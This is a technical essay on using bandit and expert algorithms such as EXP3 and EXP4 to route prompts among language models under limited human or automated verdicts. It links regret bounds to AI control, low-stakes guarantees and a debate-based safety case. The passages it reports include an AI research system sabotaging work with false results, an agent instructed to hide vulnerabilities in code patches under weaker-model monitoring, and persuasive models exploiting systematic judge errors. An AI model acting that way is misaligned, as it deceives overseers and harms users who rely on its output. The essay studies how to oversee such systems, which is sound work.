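The simplest method, which Beygelzimer and colleagues describe for independently drawn prompts, calls the oracle once. The learner picks models at random for on the order of T^(2/3) rounds, uses the oracle to find the best rule on those rounds, and follows that rule from then on. Its regret is of order T^(2/3)(M ln N)^(1/3). For eight models, a million rules and 100,000 rounds, that is about 10,300 ignoring constants, compared with 3,300 for EXP4.

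Dudík and colleagues showed in 2011 that a learner with an oracle can achieve the √T rate when prompts and losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Agarwal and colleagues gave a much faster algorithm in *Taming the Monster* (2014). Their learner keeps a short list of rules with probabilities that must meet two conditions on past prompts. First, the rules on the list must have low estimated regret. Second, for every rule in the class, the models it would choose must get enough probability to keep the estimate of its loss from being too noisy, though rules that already look bad can have noisier estimates. The learner can't check the second condition for each rule separately, but one call to the oracle finds a rule that violates it, if there is one. The learner adds that rule to the list and checks again.

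This works because past prompts are representative of future ones, so probabilities that explore enough on the old prompts will also explore enough on the new. That argument fails when prompts and losses are adversarial. Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that some adversarial problems require computing time that grows as a power of N, not as its logarithm, even if the learner sees every candidate's loss and can use an oracle to find the best candidate so far in a single step. EXP4's regret bound still holds for such problems, but nobody could run the algorithm on 10⁹⁴ candidates. The result applies to learners that know nothing about the class beyond the oracle's answers, so it doesn't rule out efficient algorithms for structured classes such as the topic assignments.

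## What it costs to run the candidates and judge their answers

A regret bound is stated in terms of rounds, but an overseer also has to run the models and grade their answers. Suppose eight language models serve 100,000 prompts. EXP3 runs only the model it picks for each prompt. EXP4 also needs the other seven models' probabilities for the answer, which adds 700,000 scoring passes. Scoring a finished text is faster than writing one, because a model can process all its tokens at once. Hedge needs 800,000 answers and a verdict on each.

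### Consulting some of the candidates

In *Open Problem*, Seldin, Crammer and Bartlett (2013) asked how low the regret can be if the learner may consult only M of the N candidates in each round. They knew the answer for M = N, where the learner can run EXP4, and for M = 1, where it can achieve regret of order √(NT).

Kale solved the problem with an algorithm that splits the candidates into N/M groups of M. It keeps a weight for every candidate, and each round has four steps.

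1. The learner picks a group with probability equal to the group's total weight.
2. It consults the members of that group, mixes their recommendations by weight and draws an answer.
3. It divides the loss by the probability of picking that group and then drawing that answer.
4. It assigns this estimate to the group's members that recommended the answer, and an estimate of zero to every other candidate.

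With groups of one, this is EXP3. With a single group of N, it is EXP4. The expected regret is at most

√(2 · min(K, M) · N · T ln N / M).

The factor in front of T ln N again comes from the variance step. Kale has each candidate recommend a single answer, drawn at random from its distribution if necessary. The expected square of the estimates is then at most the number of distinct group-answer pairs the learner might draw. There are N/M groups, and each recommends at most min(K, M) answers, so there are at most (N/M) min(K, M) pairs.

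The next table gives the bounds for eight candidates and 100,000 rounds.

| Candidates consulted per round | 2 possible answers | 4 possible answers | Whole written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,824 | 1,824 | 1,824 |
| 2 | 1,824 | 1,824 | 1,824 |
| 4 | 1,290 | 1,824 | 1,824 |
| 8 | 912 | 1,290 | 1,824 |

Consulting more candidates per round lowers the regret bound only once their number, M, exceeds the number of possible answers, which never happens with whole written answers. Kale's lower bound shows why. In its construction, every candidate recommends a random answer each round, and the best candidate's answer is slightly less likely to be bad than the others'. The learner gives one answer and gets one verdict on it, which is evidence only about the consulted candidates that recommended that answer. With eight candidates and 10,000 possible answers, two candidates rarely recommend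 the same one, so the learner tests about one candidate per round however many it consults.

Kale's groups are arbitrary, but an overseer who knows which models are similar can choose better ones. Applying the variance step of EXP4's proof to each group separately replaces N · min(K, M)/M with the sum of the groups' effective numbers of actions. Suppose the eight models are two sets of four near-identical checkpoints. If each set forms a group, the sum is about 2 and the bound is about 912, the same as EXP4's, even though the learner consults only four models per round. If each group instead contains two models from each set, the sum is about 4 and the bound is 1,290.

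### Judging a random fraction of the answers

Verdicts are often the larger expense, especially when people give them. Suppose the overseer judges each answer with probability x, using a random draw that ignores both the prompt and the answer. The learner updates its weights only after a verdict, and it divides the estimated loss by x as well as by the usual probability. The estimates are still right on average. Their squares are larger by a factor of 1/x² but occur only a fraction x of the time, so the variance term grows by a factor of 1/x. With the best learning rate, EXP3's bound becomes

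√(2TN ln N / x),

and EXP4's bound grows by the same factor, 1/√x. If the overseer judges a tenth of the answers, the bound for eight models rises from 1,824 to about 5,768.

In the exchange about EXP4, Christiano remarked that judging a random fraction x of decisions gives the same bounds with 1/x times more regret. This is consistent with the factor 1/√x, because he was applying the bound to the judged rounds alone. That bound is √x times the bound for judging every round, so multiplying it by 1/x leaves a factor of 1/√x. In the example, about 10,000 rounds are judged, and EXP3's bound for that many rounds is 577. The judged rounds are a random tenth of the total, so the expected regret over all rounds is ten times the expected regret on the judged ones, and the bound is again 5,768.

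If m is the expected number of verdicts, the bound on regret per round is √(2N ln N / m), which does not depend on T. For eight models, about 13,300 verdicts are enough for a bound of 5%, whether the models answer 100,000 prompts or ten million. But the overseer has to spread the verdicts over the whole series. If they all come at the beginning, the bound does not cover the later prompts, on which a different model may be best.

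*Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) proves that regret of order T√(N/m) is unavoidable when the overseer judges only the answer given, at most m times. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives a bound that is smaller when the best candidate's losses are steady. For an overseer who judges every candidate's answer in m rounds, the bound is of order √(QT ln N / m), where Q is the sum of the squared differences between the best candidate's losses and their average. But verdicts on language models usually vary a lot between prompts. If the best model's answers are entirely bad 20% of the time and perfect otherwise, Q is 0.16T, and the rate is only 2.5 times smaller than T√(ln N / m). The theorem also requires mQ/T to be at least 1,458N² ln(NT), which is about 1.3 million for eight models and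 100,000 rounds, so it does not apply at this scale.

### One answer to every prompt, or all eight to some

An overseer who can give 100,000 verdicts can judge either one answer to every prompt or all eight answers to a random eighth of the prompts. If the overseer judges all eight, the learner can run Hedge on the judged rounds and use the current weights on the rest. Hedge's regret bound for 12,500 rounds is about 114, and multiplying it by eight gives 912 for the whole series, exactly half of EXP3's bound of 1,824.

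With equal numbers of verdicts, the factor of √8 for missing feedback disappears, and only the factor of 2 from Hedge's sharper proof remains. For very large classes, judging one answer at a time has the better guarantee. Audibert and Bubeck's results imply that the best possible rate with m verdicts is T√(N/m) for judging one answer at a time and T√(N ln N / m) for judging all N together. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the best algorithm for single answers has the bound 2√(2TN). For the same number of verdicts, this is lower than Hedge's bound only when there are more than about nine million candidates.

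Mitra and Gopalan point out another advantage of judging all the answers together. The learner divides only by the fixed probability x, whereas EXP3 also divides by a candidate's probability, which can become arbitrarily small. The learner therefore cannot produce the huge estimates that cause EXP3's bad runs.

*Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) analyzes a scheme in between, in which the learner gives one candidate's answer and then learns the losses of M − 1 others, chosen uniformly at random. With a fixed learning rate, the proof gives a regret bound of √(2NT ln N / M), so consulting more candidates lowers the bound if the overseer also judges their answers. Even with M = 2, each of the eight models has at least a 1/7 chance of being judged in each round, so no loss estimate exceeds 7.

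| What the overseer judges | Answers written | Verdicts | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to every prompt | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,824 |
| Two answers to every prompt | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,290 |
| All eight answers to one prompt in 8 | 187,500 | 100,000 | 912 |
| All eight answers to every prompt | 800,000 | 800,000 | 322 |
| One answer to one prompt in 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,768 |
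| All eight answers to one prompt in 80 | 108,750 | 10,000 | 2,884 |

An overseer who grades all eight answers before the user sees any of them can do better still by releasing the best one. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can find out the best action before it acts in up to k rounds and gets no feedback in the others. Its regret is at most

2 · min(T√(2 ln N / k), T² ln N / k²).

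With k = 12,500, which means 100,000 verdicts across eight models, this is about 266. That is lower than Hedge's bound with eight times as many verdicts.

The proof of the Hedge inequality shows where the improvement comes from. Let D be the expected difference, in a given round, between the loss of Hedge's choice and the loss of the best answer. Releasing the best answer in a random fraction x of rounds saves xD on average. The learner can also subtract the best answer's loss from all eight losses before it updates the weights. The variance term is then at most ηD/(2x), because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. With a learning rate of η = 2x², the saving cancels the variance term, and only (ln N)/(2x²) remains. For x = 1/8, that is about 67. (The theorem's figure of 266 has a larger constant and respects a strict limit on the number of judged rounds.)

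This works only if the overseer judges enough rounds. If the overseer judges all eight answers for one prompt in 80, the theorem's bound is 11,536, worse than the 2,884 for ordinary Hedge. Users also have to wait for the verdicts, so the method suits automated graders or work that isn't urgent.

The best number of verdicts depends on how much each one costs. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) adds a cost of c per observed loss to the regret and gives an algorithm whose total is of order (cN ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), plus a smaller term. Suppose a verdict costs a tenth as much as an entirely bad answer, and the overseer judges all eight answers to each prompt in a random sample. The sum of Hedge's regret bound and the grading cost is then lowest at about 12,800 verdicts, with a regret bound of about 2,550 and a grading cost of about 1,280. If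 the total number of prompts is eight times as large, the best number of verdicts only quadruples.

### Choosing which answers to judge

All these methods randomly select which prompts to judge. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* instead selects prompts based on how informative they would be to the learner. It also compares the learner with the best model for each prompt, which is a stronger benchmark. The paper draws its motivation from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked several models' answers to the same prompts. Among six of these models, a version of GPT-4 won most often, but only 31.9% of the time.

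To bound regret against this benchmark, the paper assumes, as Sridhar and colleagues do, that each model's expected reward is a linear function of the prompt's d coordinates. Judging a model's answer to one prompt then also gives evidence about its answers to similar prompts.

The paper's algorithm for judging all models together, LimFullFeed, collects feedback once every T/m rounds. It searches all past prompts that have not been judged and picks the one that most increases the determinant of V, a matrix that sums the products xxᵀ for the judged prompt vectors x. This favors prompts unlike those already judged, where the predictions are least certain. LimBanFeed, the version that judges one answer at a time, keeps a separate matrix for each model and routes each prompt to the model with the highest plausible reward. Once a model has answered T/m prompts since it was last judged, the overseer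 judges one of its past answers.

With N models (the paper calls this number K) and feedback in m of the T rounds, the regret is of order dT/√m for LimFullFeed and dT√(N/m) for LimBanFeed, up to logarithms. Both rates are √(T/m) times larger than with feedback in every round, because T/m rounds pass between updates and no prompt in those rounds is more uncertain than the one the algorithm then selects. LimFullFeed uses N verdicts in each round with feedback, so the two rates are the same for equal numbers of verdicts.

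The paper also states lower bounds of T√d/(437√m) and TN/(437√m), but its proofs do not establish that regret grows with d or N in this way. In the examples used in the proofs, any two models' expected rewards on a prompt differ by at most about 4/√(md) for the first bound and 4/√m for the second. Even a learner that always picked the worst model would therefore have a regret of at most about 4T/√(md) or 4T/√m, respectively.

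The next table gives the measured regret on Nectar for six models, 40 features and 60,000 rounds. The baseline receives feedback equally often, but only on the current prompt.

| Rounds with feedback | All six judged, LimFullFeed | All six judged, baseline | One judged, LimBanFeed | One judged, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
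| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back made almost no difference when the overseer judged all six answers, but it reduced regret by about 28% with 10,000 single verdicts. Judging all six answers to each prompt had a much larger effect. LimFullFeed had a regret of 673 with 6,000 verdicts on 1,000 prompts, while LimBanFeed had a regret of 1,839 with 10,000 verdicts. This gap is wider than expected from the rates. One likely reason is that LimBanFeed has to give users answers from models whose quality is still uncertain, whereas LimFullFeed learns about every model regardless of which one it uses.

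Neither baseline is the best single model, so the experiment does not show how much routing improves on always using that model. The simulation may also guarantee that the linear assumption holds. For RouterBench, a second benchmark with 11 models, the paper sets each model's true parameters by fitting a linear function to the evaluations, using 40 features that capture half of the variance in the prompt vectors. If the simulated rewards come from that fit, the regret does not include losses that occur because a linear function cannot fully predict which model is best.

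The single-answer method also extends to models whose answers cost different amounts to judge, for example because some are longer. An answer that costs three times as much is judged a third as often. If zₐ is the cost of judging an answer from model a and m is now the total budget, the regret is of order dT√(Σzₐ/m). With six models, if one costs 3 per verdict and the others cost 1, the sum is 8, so the bound is about 15% higher than if every verdict cost 1.

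## Turning a regret bound into a guarantee for an overseer

In *Online guarantees and AI control* (2015), Christiano proposed using regret bounds to reason about AI systems that nobody had built yet. He considers arguments that start from an assumption such as "suppose we had an AI that could predict well". He makes the assumption precise by choosing a comparison class of predictors and calling a system good if it does as well as the best predictor in the class. The class might contain all linear classifiers, or every strategy that a living human could carry out.

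A batch guarantee covers new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano considers this almost impossible to apply rigorously, because the data that arrive after training normally come from a different distribution. He prefers an online guarantee, which is a regret bound against the candidate class that holds for any sequence of examples.

He describes the regret as logarithmic in the size of the class if the learner can evaluate a policy without using it, and typically linear if it can't. Under the bounds given earlier, this describes the number of rounds a learner needs. Hedge needs about 200 ln N rounds to bring its regret bound down to 5% of rounds, and EXP3 needs about 800N ln N. The regret itself is linear in the extreme case where one candidate is always right and the other N − 1 are always wrong in different ways. A learner that tries them in random order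 then makes (N − 1)/2 mistakes on average before it finds the good one.

Christiano also describes how a system could satisfy an online guarantee and still fail when it matters. If it predicts some trivial detail far better than any human, it builds up a lead over the comparison class, and that lead can offset the losses from getting important questions completely wrong. For example, a system that beats the best candidate by 0.02 per round on 99,000 unimportant prompts gains a lead of 1,980. It could then fail completely on 1,000 important prompts that the best candidate answers perfectly, and its regret would still be negative.

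He proposes adding simple modifications of the system to the class of candidates, such as a human who consults the system but can overrule it on important decisions, though he calls this approach unsatisfying. EXP4 follows a fixed formula and doesn't plan, but one of its candidates might have exactly this pattern of strengths and failures, and EXP4 would favor it. If the overseer can recognise the important prompts in advance, a separate copy of the learner can handle them. With eight models and 1,000 such prompts, EXP3's regret bound on those prompts alone is about 182.

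### Low stakes

In 2021, Christiano described a setting in which a bound on the total would be enough. Stakes are low if no small number of decisions can do much harm, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use his definition, which has two parameters:

- ρ is the largest difference in utility that any single decision can make.
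- k is the delay before retraining. Developers can train the system on everything up to round t before it makes its decision in round t + k.

The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve. Suppose the worst possible decision costs $100 (ρ), the delay is ten decisions (k) and the system makes a million decisions (T). Ignoring constants, ρk√T is then $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 10 cents per decision. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, the bound would not be useful.

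In Christiano's argument, the value of a decision is the expected utility of making it and then behaving in an aligned way in every later round. One can start with a series of aligned decisions and replace them with the system's actual decisions one at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the expected utility by the difference in value between the aligned decision and the actual one, so the total shortfall over T rounds is the sum of T such differences. This sum has the same form as regret, except that the losses can be as large as ρ.

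If developers could train on these utilities, any method with a regret bound would limit the shortfall. The argument also covers changes in the prompts. A system may do badly for a while after a change, but further training corrects this, and the bound already includes the utility lost while the system adapts.

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the latest loss, but its regret bound requires convex losses. Convexity ensures that extrapolating linearly from the slope at the current parameters never underestimates how much better another setting would have been. Without convexity, the extrapolation can underestimate this, as in the earlier example of linearized regret in routing.

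Christiano acknowledges that neural network losses are not convex and that he can't easily prove the bound for them. He expects something similar to hold anyway, because optimization failures should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method would have to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. These reasons are plausible but don't prove the bound. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes the same limitation in its alignment research agenda, saying that learning theory shows when training gets close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex.

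EXP4 avoids this problem because it adjusts only the weights it assigns to the candidates, not the candidates' own parameters. Its expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the candidates' losses, which is linear in the weights and therefore convex, however complicated the candidates are.

In exchange, the overseer has to accept a weaker benchmark. Christiano compares the system with an aligned model of similar ability, and that model can improve as training continues. EXP4's bound compares the learner with the best of N existing policies, and it holds even if all of them are bad. Gradient descent might produce a model better than all N, whereas EXP4 can only choose among their answers.

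A delay of k rounds increases regret less here than the formula ρk√T suggests. If verdicts arrive k rounds late, the overseer can run k copies of EXP3 in rotation, so that each copy receives the verdict on its last prompt before it handles the next. Each copy handles T/k prompts, and their regret bounds add up to √(2kTN ln N). For eight models, 100,000 prompts and a delay of ten, the total is about 5,768, or √10 times the bound without delay.

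### Premises and conclusion

All the bounds so far concern the overseer's verdicts, but the overseer cares about how good the answers really are. Let the true loss of an answer be the verdict the overseer would give with unlimited time and knowledge. A guarantee about true losses needs four premises.

1. The overseer fixes the N candidates before the first round, and their answers don't depend on the learner's earlier choices.
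2. All verdicts and true losses lie between 0 and 1.
3. The overseer judges every answer that the learner gives.
4. The verdict on any answer that a candidate might give is within ε of its true loss.

If R is the bound on expected regret, it follows that

average true loss of the learner ≤ average true loss of the truly best candidate + R/T + 2ε,

where the learner's loss is an average over its random draws. The derivation takes three steps.

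1. By the fourth premise, the learner's average true loss is at most its average verdict plus ε.
2. By the regret bound, the learner's average verdict is at most R/T above the lowest average verdict of any candidate. The truly best candidate may not have the lowest average verdict, but its average can't be below the lowest. The learner is therefore at most R/T above the truly best candidate too.
3. By the fourth premise again, the truly best candidate's average verdict is at most its average true loss plus ε.

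The error enters twice because the overseer may be too lenient with the learner's answers and too harsh on the best candidate's. The overseer never sees most of the best candidate's answers, so the fourth premise must also cover the verdicts the overseer would have given on them.

For eight models and 100,000 prompts, EXP3 gives an R/T of about 1.8%. If ε is 5%, the learner's average true loss is guaranteed to be at most 11.8 percentage points above that of the best model. If the best model's true loss is 0.20, this upper bound is 0.318. For a bound that holds in 99% of runs, Neu's method with one action per model gives an R/T of about 6.5%, which raises the bound to 0.365.

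Most of the 11.8 points come from the judge. Quadrupling the number of prompts lowers the total only to 10.9 points, while reducing ε from 5% to 4% lowers it to 9.8.

An overseer who judges only a random sample of answers can judge each one more carefully. Christiano's companion essay, *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, proposes this for a learner scored by a human overseer. The overseer can ask other AI systems to look for flaws, compare the answer with a proposed alternative, or wait to see how a plan turns out. Judging a tenth of the answers raises R/T from 1.8% to 5.8%, but the guarantee still improves if the extra care lowers ε by more than about two percentage points.

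### Errors that favor one candidate

The term 2ε is a worst case, and some judging errors do much less damage. Suppose answers are either right or wrong and the overseer gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random. A right answer has an expected verdict of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.95. The expected judged difference between any two candidates is therefore 0.9 times the true difference, so the regret in true losses is at most R/0.9. This guarantees that the learner is within 2.0 percentage points of the best model, instead of 11.8.

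*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction for protocols that consult people. A protocol can overcome noise in their judgments by consulting them often enough, but it needs another way to handle questions on which they are systematically wrong.

A systematic error is harmless if it affects every candidate equally. For example, an overseer who adds 0.05 to every loss does not change how the candidates compare. Errors are dangerous when they favor one candidate over another.

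Suppose there are two models. The more accurate one has a true loss of 0.20 in every round, but its answers are full of caveats, so the overseer assigns them a loss of 0.25. The more persuasive one has a true loss of 0.29, but the overseer misses some of its mistakes and assigns it 0.24. Both verdicts are off by 0.05.

The persuasive model is better by 0.01 per round when judged by the verdicts. EXP3's regret bound therefore limits how often the learner can use the accurate model, as the next table shows.

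| Rounds | Largest possible average share of answers from the accurate model | Smallest possible average true loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 53% | 0.243 |
| 1 million | 17% | 0.275 |
| 10 million | 5.3% | 0.285 |
| 100 million | 1.7% | 0.289 |

A learner that chose between the two models by tossing a coin would have an average true loss of 0.245. EXP3 starts out choosing the same way, but its true loss rises as it receives more verdicts, because it learns more and more reliably which model the overseer prefers, and that model has the higher true loss.

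Selection also makes an overall error rate misleading. Suppose an audit of equally many answers from eight models finds that 5% of the verdicts are wrong. If all the wrong verdicts concern one model, 40% of the verdicts on that model are wrong. If those wrong verdicts are all too lenient, the learner may end up using that model for almost every prompt, which would bring the error rate in use close to 40%.

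In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI agents that do alignment research. They argue that optimization concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. EXP4 applies this kind of optimization pressure just by choosing among finished models. Human judges may well make errors of this kind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases can lead evaluators to make systematic errors when checking the work of more capable models.

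An overseer should therefore estimate the error separately for each candidate, for example by having experts recheck a random sample of verdicts. With 400 rechecked answers per model, or 3,200 in total, an estimated error rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. It also helps to look at the gap between candidates. UK AISI's team suggests assuming that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions and reporting uncertainty whenever errors of that size could change the result. With ε = 5%, judging errors alone could produce a lead of up to 0.10 in the average verdict between two models, so they could explain the persuasive model's lead of 0.01.

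Rechecking finds only the errors that the experts can see. Christiano pointed out in 2015 that if nobody can ever produce data that distinguish the right answer from the overseer's answer, nobody can test which one a system has learned to give. In that case, the premise about ε has to be supported by an argument about the judge, because collecting more verdicts can't establish it.

### A safety case based on debate

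Buhl and colleagues try to supply such an argument by sketching a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The system works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

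The developers train the system through debate. One model argues for an answer by breaking it down into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that simulates human judgment decides the outcome, which determines the rewards. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both models close to their best possible play.
2. Under such play, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
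3. Online training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate errors at that rate.

(In the sketch, ε is the system's error rate, not the overseer's.)

Online training means debate continues after deployment. The judge evaluates every answer and action, and the developers retrain the system every k steps. Without this, the system might behave well in training but differently after deployment. A finished paper also has to pass several debates run by a separately trained checker.

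For the fourth claim, the sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as possible, so the risk depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. If it takes 50 and the system carries out 1,000 actions before each reset, an error rate of 1% would produce about ten bad actions on average between resets, which is not enough. But if the 1% is an average over 100 such periods, it allows 1,000 bad actions, and 50 of them could fall in one period. UK AISI acknowledges this problem in its agenda. Standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, while a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur.

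The sketch also gives a version in terms of regret, of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The first term shrinks relative to T, but the second does not. With ρ and k equal to 1, ε′ at 5% and 100,000 rounds, the terms are about 316 and 5,000, ignoring constants. As in the overseer's guarantee, the error that training can't remove matters much more than the regret from learning. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random judging errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones.

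They say that with a perfect training objective, the total utility would be close to that of "an aligned system", but they don't say which system this comparator is or how capable it is. Their main argument doesn't need a comparator, because a limit on the fraction of wrong answers is an absolute standard. It does need evidence that training has found something close to the best play.

The sketch lacks that evidence, which is a major gap. A model might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out. EXP4 doesn't have this problem when it chooses among a fixed list of candidates, because the learner decides how often to try each one. But it can't measure how well a candidate would have answered with more effort.

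Debate could provide the verdicts while EXP4 chooses among the models. The regret bound would then cover the choice of model, and the debate would have to keep the judging error small. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case accompanies a system throughout its life. The overseer's guarantee may also need updating. The regret bound holds even if the prompts change, but an estimate of ε from the first month may be wrong a year later, when the learner relies on a different model or receives different questions.

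### A fixed target instead of a best candidate

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that keeps the average loss close to or below a target α, such as 5%, that the overseer chooses. This guarantee does not involve a best policy. The method requires a baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human, that has zero loss in every situation.

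In each round, an agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. A group of weaker models also scores every action. For each action, the method adds up how far the weaker models' scores differ from their scores for the baseline, multiplies the sum by λ and subtracts the result from the usefulness score. It then takes the action with the highest remaining score. After observing the loss ℓ, it changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where η is a step size and α is the target loss. The method therefore becomes more cautious after a loss above the target and less cautious after one below it.

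If the weaker models' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline, there is some value of λ, written λ̄, above which the method always chooses the baseline. From then on the loss is zero and λ falls again, so λ can never exceed λ̄ + η. Since λ rises by η(ℓ − α) in each round, the average loss over T rounds is exactly α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. It follows that

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

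where λ₀ is the starting value. With α = 5%, λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the bound is 6.1% after 1,000 rounds and about 5.01% after 100,000.

The extra term shrinks as 1/T rather than 1/√T because the method doesn't have to find the best policy. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful system, since a method that always chose the baseline would also satisfy it. Overman and Bayati tested their method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch using ten calls.

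| Method | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The vulnerability rates stayed close to the targets, but at the 5% target the system solved only seven more problems than the baseline. The experimenters also knew which patches carried the instruction, so the method received exact losses. An overseer of a deployed system rarely has these.

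Overman and Bayati also analyze imperfect losses. Noise that averages to zero adds a term that shrinks as 1/√T, while arbitrary errors of up to σ can permanently add as much as σ. With a target of 5% and systematic errors of up to 5%, the true average loss could stay at 10%. The error counts twice in the overseer's regret guarantee because the overseer might also misjudge the best candidate's answers, but only once here because there is no best candidate to compare against.

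Whether a baseline with zero loss exists depends on what the loss measures. If it counts only harmful answers, handing the prompt to a human may have zero loss. If it also counts unhelpful answers, a refusal has nonzero loss, and the theorem no longer applies.

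## What is lost when no candidate is good

The overseer's guarantee limits how far the learner can fall behind the best candidate, but it puts no limit on the best candidate's own loss. The policy an overseer would really want may not be among the candidates, and perhaps nobody has built it yet. The learner's average loss exceeds that policy's by

approximation gap + regret/T,

where the approximation gap is the average loss of the best candidate minus that of the policy the overseer wants.

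Suppose eight models answer medical questions. All eight give false but persuasive answers on the same 10% of prompts and perfect answers on the rest. The learner can only give answers that some candidate would give, so about 10,000 of its 100,000 answers are bad whichever models it follows. EXP3's regret bound of 1,824 does not include these 10,000. The actual regret is zero, because the eight models are equally good.

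Over a million prompts, there are 100,000 bad answers, while the regret bound grows only to 5,768. The bound on regret per round falls from 1.8% to 0.6%. The approximation gap, however, stays at 10% as long as the mix of prompts stays the same, because more verdicts can help the learner choose among the candidates but don't change what the candidates write.

### Three kinds of gap

If every candidate fails on the same prompts, no method of choosing among them can help on those prompts. When no other model is known to handle them either, the overseer can only refuse them or pass them to a person. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 older language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 were wrong on 160 of them, about 1.3%. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than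 one option was correct. The paper treats these as exceptions, but they show that an apparent failure of every candidate can be the grader's mistake.

The gap is easier to close if different candidates succeed on different prompts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best one was right on 90.5% of the questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. All 15 therefore failed on 1.6%, and on another 7.9% the best model was wrong but some other model was right. (Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question often include the correct option.)

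Taking the majority answer of all 15 models did worse than the best model alone, at 84.3%. The paper concludes that consensus can't recover the missing answers and that better individual models or better access to sources are necessary. This conclusion applies to methods that never find out which answers were right. A learner that receives verdicts can compete with routing rules instead. With 15 models and 100,000 rounds, expanding the class from constant rules to a million rules adds about 3.6 percentage points to the regret bound. The larger class improves the guarantee if its best rule recovers more than 3.6 of the 7.9 points.

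The best model may also change over time, for example because the prompts change subject halfway through. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.10 in the first half of the series and 0.50 in the second, and another model has the reverse. Either model alone averages 0.30, but switching from the first to the second at the halfway point gives 0.10. With eight models, there are about 5.6 million schedules that switch at most once. If EXP4 treats each schedule as a routing rule, its regret bound is about 5,000, and the guaranteed average loss falls from about 0.318 to 0.150.

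With up to five switches, there are about 10²⁸ schedules and the bound is about 10,200, but nobody has to list them. An algorithm by Neu, EXP3-SIX, keeps just one weight per model. After each update, it takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it evenly among all the models, so a model that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly once it improves. For eight models and up to S switches, the regret is at most

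2√(16TS ln(8T/(δS)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For five switches and 99% confidence, this is about 23% of rounds after 100,000 rounds and 7.8% after a million.

Finally, all eight candidates may be mediocre while a much better policy, such as a newer model, exists outside the class. The remedy is to add that policy to the class. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano notes that a comparison class can include algorithms that learn from data. A candidate could therefore be a model that its developers keep retraining on their own data. The learner would then be compared with that model's performance over all rounds, including the early rounds when the model was still bad.

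### Detecting a bad class

The overseer can see directly when the learner's average judged loss is too high, and the regret bound helps explain why. Every candidate's average judged loss is at least the learner's average minus R/T, where R is now the regret bound. Suppose the learner's average is 0.15 after 100,000 rounds with eight models. R/T is 0.018, so no candidate has an average below 0.132. If the overseer wanted 0.05, none of the candidates is good enough, and it is pointless to wait for the learner to find a better one among them.

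The same average after 1,000 rounds would not rule out that one of the models made no mistakes, because R/T is then 0.18.

Even after 100,000 rounds, this conclusion could be wrong, because 0.018 bounds only the expected regret. In an unlucky run, plain EXP3 might average 0.15 although one candidate averages 0.05. With Neu's high-probability version of EXP3, R is about 5,700 for 95% confidence, so the overseer can conclude only that no candidate averages below 0.093. For 99% confidence, that threshold drops to 0.085.

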